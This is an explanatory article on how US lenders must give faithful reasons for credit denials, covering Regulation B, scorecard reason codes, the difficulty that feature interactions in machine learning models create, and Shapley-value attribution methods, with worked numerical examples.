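# Faithful reason codes for individual decisions made by nonlinear machine learning models

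## Reason codes and the additive scorecards they came from

A reason code is a short standard statement of a factor that counted against a person in one decision, such as "length of employment" or "excessive obligations in relation to income". A US lender that declines a credit application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and it usually gives about four reason codes. Many of the models used for these decisions are scorecards, which award points for each item in an applicant's record and add them up, so a lender can read the reasons directly from the points. Some lenders now use machine learning models in which the effect of one item depends on the values of others, and these models have no table of points. The lender still owes the applicant reasons, so it has to work out from the model's behavior which factors counted most, and it may get this wrong.

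### Who receives reasons, and why

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to explain refusals. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011. A lender sends an adverse action notice after a denial or similar decision. People who already have credit can also receive one, such as when a lender closes their account.

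CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the outcome is adverse, the notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. The lender must supply the reasons within 30 days of such a request. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally, and looser rules apply to credit for businesses with revenue above $1 million.

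Congress hoped the notices would discourage discrimination, on the theory that a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to refuse for a forbidden reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this theory to the legislative history and note that it mainly targets direct discrimination, where a lender treats someone worse because of a protected trait. The theory depends on accurate notices, because a lender free to name any plausible factor could refuse someone because of religion and write "limited credit experience" on the form.

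The notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve a later application or correct an error. For example, an applicant who has never missed a payment but whose notice lists "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" has good reason to check the credit report behind the decision. The sample notices in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* state that applicants can get a free copy of the report if they request it within 60 days, and that they have a right to dispute what it contains.

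### What a stated reason must be

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the refusal followed from internal policy, is not enough. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation, requires that the stated reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons may come only from factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, for example, the lender must say "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

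The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. This leniency fits poorly with the educational purpose. It does little harm with length of residence, because most people can guess the direction, but more with a factor such as the number of open accounts, where an applicant could reasonably wonder whether they had too many or too few.

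The number of reasons isn't fixed either, though the bureau considers a list of more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary sets no threshold for how much a factor must have contributed to count as "principal". This rarely matters much with a dozen scored items, but with several hundred, the four largest contributions may account for only a modest part of the result, and a lender that lists only those four has to decide that the others were minor.

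Reasons must also come from the part of the process that produced the refusal, so an explanation of a scoring model is appropriate only when the score decided the case. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. If a bankruptcy triggers automatic denial, the lender must name the bankruptcy.

Standard wording may tempt a lender to pick the nearest reason instead of the accurate one. One of the CFPB's sample forms is a checklist of 23 reasons with a blank line for "other", and guidance in the same appendix forbids ticking an entry that is merely close. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

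The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score in an adverse decision to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Key factors explain the credit score, which often comes from an outside company, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision, which may also have depended on income, collateral or the lender's own model. The two lists can overlap, but CFPB commentary explicitly states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give principal reasons.

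Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation accurately represents what the model did for a particular input, though tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulatory text and the purposes of the notices require faithfulness. Because faithfulness concerns whether the explanation matches the model, "age of automobile" can be a faithful reason if a badly designed model relied on it. A sensible-sounding reason is unfaithful if the model gave that factor no weight.

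### The law as of December 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. Its 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, but the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all stayed the same, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organization that writes for consumer lawyers, points out (NCLC, 2025). The bureau cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not criticize the content of any particular document. NCLC has an interest in reading the withdrawal narrowly, but the text of the rules supports that reading. For instance, the ban on ticking the nearest box is in the appendix to Regulation B and never depended on a circular.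 However, the bureau also announced that it was scaling back its own enforcement and leaving much of the work to others, so a lender with careless reason codes may face less federal scrutiny than in 2023.

A larger revision of Regulation B followed, published on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It removed liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral policies that fall more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups. The amendments in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) leave the notice duty in section 1002.9 unchanged, and one revised comment repeats that a lender must send the usual notice when it rejects someone who does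 not qualify for one of these programs.

Two civil rights and community development groups sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the suit as a challenge to those three changes, none of which concerns the notices. If anything, the revision makes accurate reasons more important, because direct discrimination is still illegal under the regulation and is what the notices are best suited to discourage.

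In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated credit assessment may demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law effective 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct it. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

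### How a scorecard yields reasons

Most scoring models use a familiar set of features from credit bureau records. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research center FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks, lists payment history, utilization (the share of available credit a person is already using), length of credit history, the mix of account types and recent new credit. A scorecard divides each feature into bands and assigns points to each band. For example, utilization under 30 percent might earn 55 points, utilization between 30 and 70 percent 35 points, and anything higher 15 points. The applicant's score is the sum of the points for all features, and the lender approves applicants whose score reaches a cutoff.

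For example, a scorecard might have three features and a cutoff of 110 points. An applicant earns 20 points for payment history, 15 for utilization and 30 for length of credit history. The total is 65, so the lender declines the application. To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant with those who met the cutoff, one feature at a time.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for passing applicants | Shortfall |
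|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Utilization | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| File age | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 125 | 60 |

Ranked by shortfall, payment history is the first reason, utilization the second, and file age a distant third. A notice that names the first two covers 55 of the 60 missing points. Whether it should also name file age depends on how one interprets the word "principal".

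CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods that are close to this one. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. This choice can change the ranking. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. The sample letter for credit scoring also makes a comparison, listing the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

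The method works because a scorecard is an additive model, one whose score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

score = f₁(payment history) + f₂(utilization) + f₃(file age)

The difference between the applicant's score and the average score of passing applicants splits into the same three parts, and the shortfalls add up to exactly 60 points. The order in which the features are compared doesn't matter. Raising this applicant's payment history to the passing average adds 30 points whether utilization stays at 15 points or has already risen to 40. Once the lender has chosen a comparison group, each feature therefore has a single, definite contribution, and reason codes based on these contributions are faithful almost by construction.

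An additive model can include curved or stepped effects for individual variables. FinRegLab gives the example of debt-to-income ratios, where risk may climb gradually up to some threshold and steeply after it. The effect of utilization can even change direction, with lower risk among moderate users of credit than among people who almost never borrow or who are close to their limits. A scorecard handles both patterns by assigning points to each band of values. A notice that cites "utilization" is vague in the second case, since it could mean too much or too little, but the shortfall in points is still exact.

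### Log-odds

Scorecard points are usually rescaled log-odds of default. If *p* is the probability that an applicant will default, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A default probability of 50 percent gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39, and 5 percent gives log-odds of about −2.94. Logistic regression, the standard technique behind traditional credit models, estimates the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, so its output converts easily into points.

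Suppose a lender sets its scale so that every 20 points halve the odds of default. The declined applicant, with 65 points, is 60 points below someone with the passing average of 125. That is three halvings, so the applicant's odds of default are eight times as high. In log-odds, the gap is about 2.08, of which payment history accounts for 1.04, utilization for 0.87 and file age for 0.17. Converting points to log-odds changes the units but not the ranking of the three factors. It also flips the sign, because more points mean less risk on a typical scorecard, whereas higher log-odds of default mean more risk.

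The choice of scale matters for explanations because a model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability. A feature that doubles the odds of default always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but it raises one applicant's probability from 5 percent to 9.5 percent and another's from 40 percent to 57 percent. Anyone who divides up the probability among features therefore has to deal with effects that depend on the rest of the record, which the scorecard itself does not have. Either scale works for the approval decision alone, since declining everyone above a 10 percent default probability is the same as declining everyone whose log-odds exceed about −2.2.

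### Models that are not additive

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may be a serious warning on a card that its owner uses all the time but may mean much less on a card that the owner hardly uses. An additive model has to give the missed payment the same points in both cases.

Traditional developers partly handled such patterns by dividing applicants into segments and building a separate scorecard for each, so that a feature could earn different points in different segments. Each segment's model was still additive, so the reasons could still come from a table. But dividing applicants by hand is slow and prone to error, and according to FinRegLab most segmented models have fewer than a dozen segments. Machine learning methods search for useful combinations automatically and may explore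 hundreds of variations, which is a large part of why they often predict default better.

The two main families are boosted trees and neural networks. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilization exceeds 70 percent and then whether the file is under three years old, and assigns a number to each final group. A boosted tree model, such as XGBoost, adds up the numbers from many small trees, often hundreds. Training builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. In a credit model, the total is typically a log-odds. The model would be additive in the features if every tree used only one feature, but when a tree uses two, the number it assigns can depend on both together. A neural network works in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a nonlinear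 function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and a final weighted sum gives the log-odds. Because the nonlinear function is applied to a mix of features, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

The scorecard method starts from the applicant's points for each feature, which a model with interactions does not supply. Suppose a missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds of an applicant who uses the card heavily and 0.2 to those of an applicant who rarely uses it. The missed payment then has no points of its own until someone specifies how much the applicant uses the card. It is also unclear whether the extra 0.7 for the heavy user should count against the missed payment, the heavy use or both. The legal benchmark has the same gap. The bureau accepts other methods whose results are substantially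 similar to those of its two examples, but both examples also start from a separate score for each factor.

According to FinRegLab, lenders have dealt with this in two ways. Some restrict the model's structure, its inputs and the relationships it may learn, so that it is easier to understand. Others combine some restrictions with post hoc explanation techniques, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a given score without changing the model.

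## Why interactions leave no single correct share for each feature

A model can be nonlinear because it has curves or because it has interactions. Only interactions cause trouble for reason codes.

### Curves and interactions

Suppose an additive model includes the term 2.5u², where u is utilization. For an applicant at 80 percent utilization, this term adds 1.6 to the log-odds of default. To explain a denial, the lender compares the applicant with a reference, which is another record or set of records. If the reference is at 20 percent, its term is 0.1, so utilization accounts for 1.5 of the difference between the two scores. That figure stays the same whatever the two files show about payment history or file age. An extra percentage point of utilization matters four times as much at 80 percent as at 20 percent, but the effect of that point depends only on utilization.

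The same holds for any sum of curves. If g is the curve for one feature, that feature contributes g(applicant's value) − g(reference value), and the contributions add up to the whole difference. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from this case in a method they developed at the bank Wells Fargo. They then show that the difficulty appears even in a model with no curves:

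log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

For any fixed x₂, the score is a straight line in x₁ with slope b₁ + b₁₂x₂. The two features interact because this slope depends on x₂. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, also explain that if two features do not interact, the score is a sum of two parts, one that does not involve the first feature and one that does not involve the second.

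A credit model can easily have both curves and interactions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses credit records simulated with a formula in which utilization has a curved term and also interacts with file age. For someone with no account 60 days overdue, raising utilization from 10 to 30 percent adds 0.60 to the log-odds if the file is ten years old, but subtracts 0.07 if it is one year old. The curve contributes 0.08 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the interaction. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built in this reversal, so it doesn't show how common such effects are in real lending data.

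### One gap, several ways to divide it

The problem is easiest to see with two yes-or-no features: short credit history (S) and high utilization (U). A model gives these log-odds of default:

| | Low utilization | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | −3 | −2 |
| Short history | −2.5 | 1 |

The declined applicant has a short history and high utilization, and the reference has neither. The gap between them is 4, and the lender wants to know how much of it is due to each feature.

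One option is to start from the reference and add each feature alone. A short history raises the log-odds by 0.5 and high utilization raises them by 1, which together explain only 1.5 of the gap. Another option is to start from the applicant and remove each feature alone. Removing the short history lowers the log-odds by 3 and removing the high utilization lowers them by 3.5, for a total of 6.5, which is more than the whole gap. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call the first measurement a pure effect and the second a full effect, and show that many published explanation methods use one or the other.

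The lender can make the shares add up to 4 by changing the features one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, but the shares then depend on the order of the changes.

| Rule | Short history | High utilization | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each alone to the reference | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Remove each alone from the applicant | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Change history first, then utilization | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
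| Change utilization first, then history | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Whichever of the two features, history or utilization, changes second is the top reason by a wide margin. The calculations for the two orders use the same model, applicant and reference, and neither contains a mistake.

The order can also determine whether a feature appears on the notice. Suppose the lender lists four reasons, and the applicant has three other unfavorable features that each contribute 1.5 and have no interactions. If history changes first, its share is 0.5, so it ranks fifth and the notice omits it. If utilization changes first, the notice omits utilization instead.

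This happens with real models too. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent probability of survival. They then fixed the boy's features one at a time, averaging the model's predictions over the other passengers' values for the features not yet fixed. When they fixed ticket class before age, class lowered the probability by 7 percentage points and age raised it by 81. When they fixed age first, age raised it by 27 points and class raised it by 48. The order changed which feature contributed most and whether traveling in second class counted for or against the boy.

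An attribution is a number assigned to a feature as its share of the score or score difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each depends on its own assumptions. Some reasons are still better than others. If the model does not use a feature, all four rules in the table give it zero. Some rankings are also the same whatever the order. For example, a third feature that contributed 0.2 and had no interactions would always rank below both history and utilization.

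### Isolating the joint effect

The same reasoning works for any two features in any model. It takes four scores: the reference's score f₀₀, the applicant's score f₁₁, and the scores f₁₀ and f₀₁ of two hybrid records, in which only the first or only the second feature has the applicant's value. The effects of adding each feature alone are

d₁ = f₁₀ − f₀₀ and d₂ = f₀₁ − f₀₀

and whatever remains of the gap is the joint effect, the part that appears only when both features change together:

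J = (f₁₁ − f₀₀) − d₁ − d₂ = f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀

In the example, d₁ is 0.5, d₂ is 1 and J is 2.5. These values account for every row of the earlier table. Adding each feature alone omits the joint effect, so the sum falls 2.5 short of the gap. Removing each feature alone counts the joint effect twice, so the sum is 2.5 too high. Changing the features in sequence counts it once and assigns all of it to whichever feature changes second.

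A lender could also split the joint effect. If the first feature gets a fraction t of it, the shares are

d₁ + tJ and d₂ + (1 − t)J

and they add up to the gap for every t. Short history becomes the top reason once t exceeds 0.6, and below that utilization comes first. Nothing in the model determines t. Shapley values, which average over all orders, set it at one half. In general, the ranking of two features can depend on t whenever the joint effect is larger, in absolute terms, than the difference between d₁ and d₂. In the example that difference is only 0.5, so the joint effect easily outweighs it.

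For a linear model with a product term, the joint effect is b₁₂ times the difference between applicant and reference on the first feature, times their difference on the second. The joint effect is zero if the two records match on either feature, so an interaction doesn't affect every explanation. It matters most for applicants who differ a lot from the reference on both features.

All these rules agree when there are no interactions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of attribution rules. If two rules in this class replace missing features in the same way, any difference between their answers comes from interactions. The paper's example is a model containing the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Knowing x₁ alone changes nothing on average, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. The pure effect of x₁ is therefore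 zero, but its full effect is the entire term. Among records with x₂ = 1, the term becomes 3x₁ and the two rules agree.

### When both features are needed and when either is enough

Joint effects can be positive or negative. In the extreme positive case, the "both needed" pattern, the log-odds are 1 if the applicant has both features and −3 otherwise. A model might behave this way if a missed payment counted only on a heavily used card. Adding either feature alone to the reference changes nothing, but removing either one from the applicant removes the whole gap of 4, and J is 4. The example with S and U is a milder version of this pattern.

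In the "either is enough" pattern, where J is −4, the log-odds rise to 1 as soon as the applicant has one of the features, and the other adds nothing. This could happen if one serious delinquency put an applicant in the riskiest group, so that a second could not make the score any worse. Adding either feature alone accounts for the full gap, but removing either one from an applicant who has both changes nothing.

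A lender that used only one kind of measurement could therefore end up with no reasons. Removing features one at a time doesn't change the score in the "either is enough" pattern, and neither does adding them one at a time in the "both needed" pattern. In both patterns, however, the applicant's score is 4 above the reference's, and only these two features explain the difference.

Sudjianto and Burakov describe matching patterns for a related quantity, the evidence that a credit record provides about default. If two fields are exact duplicates of one delinquency indicator, dropping either loses no information, so each gets zero. If two fields are informative only in combination, the losses from dropping each one add up to twice the total evidence. But duplicates in the data don't guarantee an "either is enough" pattern in the score. An additive model that gives points for both copies produces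 a different score when either one changes.

The sign of a joint effect also depends on the formula used. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) labels positive interactions synergistic and negative ones suppressive, and calculates them by subtracting the effects of removing each feature alone from the effect of removing both. With a fixed reference, this gives 4 − 6.5 = −2.5 for S and U, so the pair would count as suppressive even though high utilization is much worse for someone with a short history.

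### How the output scale creates interactions

Features that do not interact on one scale may interact on another. Consider an additive model:

log-odds = −3 + 1.5S + 1.5U

On the log-odds scale, history and utilization each contribute exactly 1.5, and there is no joint effect. Converted to probabilities, the risk of default is 4.7 percent with neither feature, 18.2 percent with one and 50 percent with both. Each feature alone adds 0.135 to the probability, but together they add 0.453, which leaves a joint effect of 0.183. If history changes first, it gets 0.135 and utilization gets 0.318, and the reverse order swaps the two figures. The joint effect appears because the conversion applies a nonlinear function to the sum of the contributions instead of to each one separately.

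The decision to approve or decline is an even more extreme scale, since it has only two values. If the lender declines everyone above a 20 percent risk of default, an applicant with only one of the features has an 18.2 percent risk and is approved, so a denial requires both. If the cutoff is 10 percent, either feature is enough for a denial. Both results come from the same model, which is additive in log-odds.

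Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied Shapley values for logistic regression with two independent features. They compared attributions for the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-decline decision, and found that the sign of a feature's share and which feature mattered most could depend on which of the three was explained. A feature at its average value got zero on the log-odds scale but could get a positive share of the probability. On the decision scale, the shares jumped at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it could receive quite different explanations. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the order of the most important features changed when the same model's output was expressed in probabilities.

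Nair and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, because developers usually fit credit models on that scale and the model is likely to be simpler there. This also keeps the explanation close to scorecard points. Using log-odds avoids adding interactions through the choice of scale, but any interactions the model has in log-odds remain.

### How trees and neural networks produce interactions

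In a decision tree, interactions come from the paths. Friedman and Popescu write each path as a product of conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. A path that requires utilization above 70 percent and a file under three years old affects the score only if both are true, much like the term b₁₂x₁x₂. A path in a tree with L final groups can combine up to L − 1 features, so a tree with a single split uses only one. Developers can therefore limit the number of features in an interaction, called its order, by limiting the number of splits on a path.

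A path with two features doesn't prove that the finished model has an interaction between them. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) points out that other rules in the model may cancel the interaction. For example, one tree may add 1 for applicants with a short history and high utilization, while another adds 1 for those with a short history and low utilization. Together they add 1 for a short history, regardless of utilization.

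Gosiewska and Biecek tested how often interactions appear in explanations of individual predictions. They took 50 records from each of 28 datasets, including one of German credit applications, and explained the predictions of a random forest and of boosted trees with up to one, two or three splits per path. On the credit data, their method found no interactions in the one-split model, which is additive. It found at least one interaction for 17 of the 50 applicants in the two-split model, 13 in the three-split model and 14 in the random forest. These counts are probably too low, because the method reports a pair only if its joint effect is larger than what either feature adds alone. But it also reported interactions for additive models on several other datasets. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlated features, though explaining probabilities instead of log-odds could also produce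 them.

Neural networks produce interactions much as the probability scale does, by applying a curve to a sum. For example, a unit that computes S + U − 1 and replaces negative values with zero gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A network that computes

−3 + 0.5S + U + 2.5 × max(0, S + U − 1)

reproduces all four log-odds in the first table. A single unit can also combine many more features. With ten yes-or-no features, a unit that subtracts 9 from their sum and replaces negative values with zero responds only when all ten are present. Nothing comparable to the depth of a tree limits the order of interactions here.

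These differences between model types can affect the reasons even when the decisions agree. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of them, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between tree-based and linear models to interactions, which a plain linear model cannot represent. But the models only had to give the same yes-or-no answer, so their underlying scores may have been far apart, which could explain some of the disagreement.

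### The number of possible joint effects

With three features there are eight ways to combine the applicant's values with the reference's. The gap then consists of three individual effects, three joint effects of pairs and one joint effect of all three. Fumagalli and colleagues give an example that shows how quickly the simple measurements go wrong:

score = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

If the applicant has a value of 1 on every feature and the reference has 0, the gap is 5. Adding each feature alone explains a total of 3. Removing each feature alone gives a total of 8, because this counts the pair's effect twice and the trio's effect three times.

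K features have 2ᴷ combinations, counting the empty one, which gives the reference's score, and the K single features, which give the individual effects. Each of the remaining combinations can have its own joint effect, so there can be up to 1,013 joint effects for ten features and more than a million for twenty. Many may be zero. A boosted tree model with at most three splits per path, for example, can have no more than 165 nonzero joint effects for ten features. Even so, a complete list would be useless to an applicant.

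The full calculation also requires a lot of computation. Nair and colleagues consider it manageable for up to about 20 features and suggest combining related features if there are more. Sudjianto and Burakov group their features into six blocks, such as delinquency and file age, so each comparison between an applicant and a reference record needs only 64 scores. Even with all 64 scores, the lender has to choose how to divide the joint effects among the blocks.

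## Shapley values and the division of joint effects

In the example with short history and high utilization, history gets 0.5 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. Utilization gets the average of 1 and 3.5, which is 2.25. The two values add up to the whole gap of 4, and utilization is the top reason by a modest margin.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 to solve a problem in game theory, which was how players should divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined. In a credit model, the features correspond to the players, and the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score corresponds to the earnings.

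### The formula

With K features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(T) × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], where w(T) = |T|! × (K − |T| − 1)! / K!

Here T is a set of features without i, and |T| is its size. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. The function v gives each set a value, which in the running example is the score of a hybrid record with the applicant's values for the features in T and the reference's values for the others. The expression in square brackets is then the effect of changing feature i after the features in T have changed.

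The weight w(T) is the fraction of the K! possible feature orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. The features before i can be arranged in |T|! ways, and those after it in (K − |T| − 1)! ways. With two features, both weights are one half, which gives the simple average above.

The formula splits every joint effect equally among the features involved. History gets its separate effect of 0.5 plus half of the joint effect of 2.5, and utilization gets 1 plus the other half. In Fumagalli and colleagues' score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has a gap of 5, the first two features each get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the third gets 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33.

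### What the axioms mean for a loan decision

The usual argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only rule with a certain set of reasonable properties, called axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states four standard axioms for models.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a declined applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | The lender cannot cite a field that the model ignores |
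| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole score difference | No part of the gap is missing or counts twice |
| Linearity | The shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each | The shares for a boosted tree model are the totals of the shares for its trees |
| Symmetry | Two features get equal shares if the model treats them interchangeably and their values match in both records | If two kinds of late payment affect the score identically, neither ranks above the other |

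These four axioms determine how to divide the gap of 4 in the example. The gap has three parts: 0.5 for a short history, 1 for high utilization, and 2.5 that appears only if the applicant has both. Utilization plays no role in the first part, so its share is zero by the dummy axiom, and history gets all 0.5 by efficiency. In the same way, utilization gets all of the second part. The two features play the same role in the third part, so by symmetry each gets 1.25. Linearity allows the lender to add up each feature's shares, which total 1.75 for history and 2.25 for utilization.

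*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a similar, general proof. It breaks any game into simpler games that have a nonzero value only when every member of a particular group is present. The axioms allow only one way to divide the value of each simpler game, and therefore only one way to divide the value of the original game.

The symmetry axiom forces the equal split. Always changing history before utilization would satisfy the other three axioms, and so would giving history any other fixed fraction of the joint effect. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) method, claimed that a related set of axioms did not need symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample in the product x₁x₂x₃, with all three values equal to 1. A rule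 that always changes the features in the same order gives the last one the whole effect. This rule satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but the Shapley value of each feature is one third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition restored.

The argument for symmetry is that nothing in the model makes one feature more responsible than another for a joint effect. But a lender might have other information, such as which feature caused the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and drops symmetry so that the order of the features can reflect causal knowledge.

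### What uniqueness leaves open

The uniqueness theorem proves that once every set of features has a value, only one division satisfies the axioms. It doesn't determine those values, and a credit model doesn't supply them, because it scores only complete records. To find the value of "short history alone", a lender has to replace the applicant's utilization with something else.

Suppose the lender averages the score over a population instead of using one reference record. Half the population has a short history, half has high utilization, and the two features are independent. The average log-odds are −1.625, so the applicant's gap is 2.625 instead of 4. The Shapley values are about 1.19 for history and 1.44 for utilization. These are also the only shares that satisfy the axioms, but for a different game. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee proposed it uses another game. It averages over records that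 share the applicant's values for the features in T, which changes the results when features are correlated. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the variety of possible games ends up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" as a reason to prefer any particular Shapley method.

The lender also has to choose the output scale, which Kumar and Chandran found can change the shares, and decide what counts as a player. Sudjianto and Burakov note that if the lender treats balance, limit and utilization as one factor, that factor's share does not generally equal the sum of the three separate shares.

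Sundararajan and Najmi recommend baseline Shapley, in which a feature outside T takes its value from one fixed reference record. Even for this game, a unique division requires further axioms, because credit features such as utilization can take many values, and a rule could change them gradually instead of all at once. Suppose the score is (x₁ + x₂)³, the reference values are both 0, and the applicant's values are 5 and 1. Baseline Shapley divides the total of 216 into 170 and 46. A rule that raises both features gradually and in proportion also satisfies all four axioms, but gives 180 and 36.

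Sundararajan and Najmi single out baseline Shapley by adding two requirements and some technical conditions. The first requirement is that a feature's units must not matter, so measuring file age in years instead of months leaves its share unchanged. The second is that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising the applicant's value must not reduce that feature's share. For example, if the model always treats more inquiries as riskier, an extra inquiry should not make inquiries look less important. *Explaining Risks* (2025) also chooses baseline Shapley for financial models, partly because experts often know in advance which way a feature should move the score.

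### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues applied baseline Shapley to adverse action notices in 2022. Their procedure needs a fitted model, a declined applicant's record and a reference record. The reference can be any record the model would approve, but the choice affects the result. The procedure creates hybrids by swapping values between the two records, scores each hybrid in log-odds, and averages the effects of the swaps.

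For two features, let f(D, A) be the score of a hybrid with the declined applicant's value for the first feature and the approved record's value for the second. The share of the first feature is

E₁ = ½ [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½ [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

This takes four model evaluations, and the same four scores also give the share of the second feature. With three features there are eight records to score, and the share of the first is

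E₁ = ⅓ [f(D, D, D) − f(A, D, D)] + ⅙ [f(D, A, D) − f(A, A, D)] + ⅙ [f(D, D, A) − f(A, D, A)] + ⅓ [f(D, A, A) − f(A, A, A)]

The weights come from the six possible orders in which the three features can change. The first feature changes before both of the others in two orders and after both in two. In the remaining two it changes between them, once after the second feature and once after the third.

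For K features, the full calculation takes 2ᴷ evaluations. The general formula in Nair and colleagues' paper omits the "− 1" from (K − |T| − 1)!, so an implementation needs the standard Shapley weights instead. With two features, the printed formula would give weights of 1 and ½, and the shares would not add up to the gap.

The calculation is much shorter if the model is a sum of known parts that each involve only a few features. A model with 20 features built from pairs needs 760 evaluations of its parts, compared with more than a million for the full method. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) derives exact formulas that work even when the parts are unknown, as long as the largest number of features that can interact at once is known. In a boosted tree model, the limit on splits per path is an upper bound on that number.

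In the linear model with a product term, the share of the first feature has a simple form:

E₁ = (difference in x₁) × [b₁ + b₁₂ × (average of the two records' values of x₂)]

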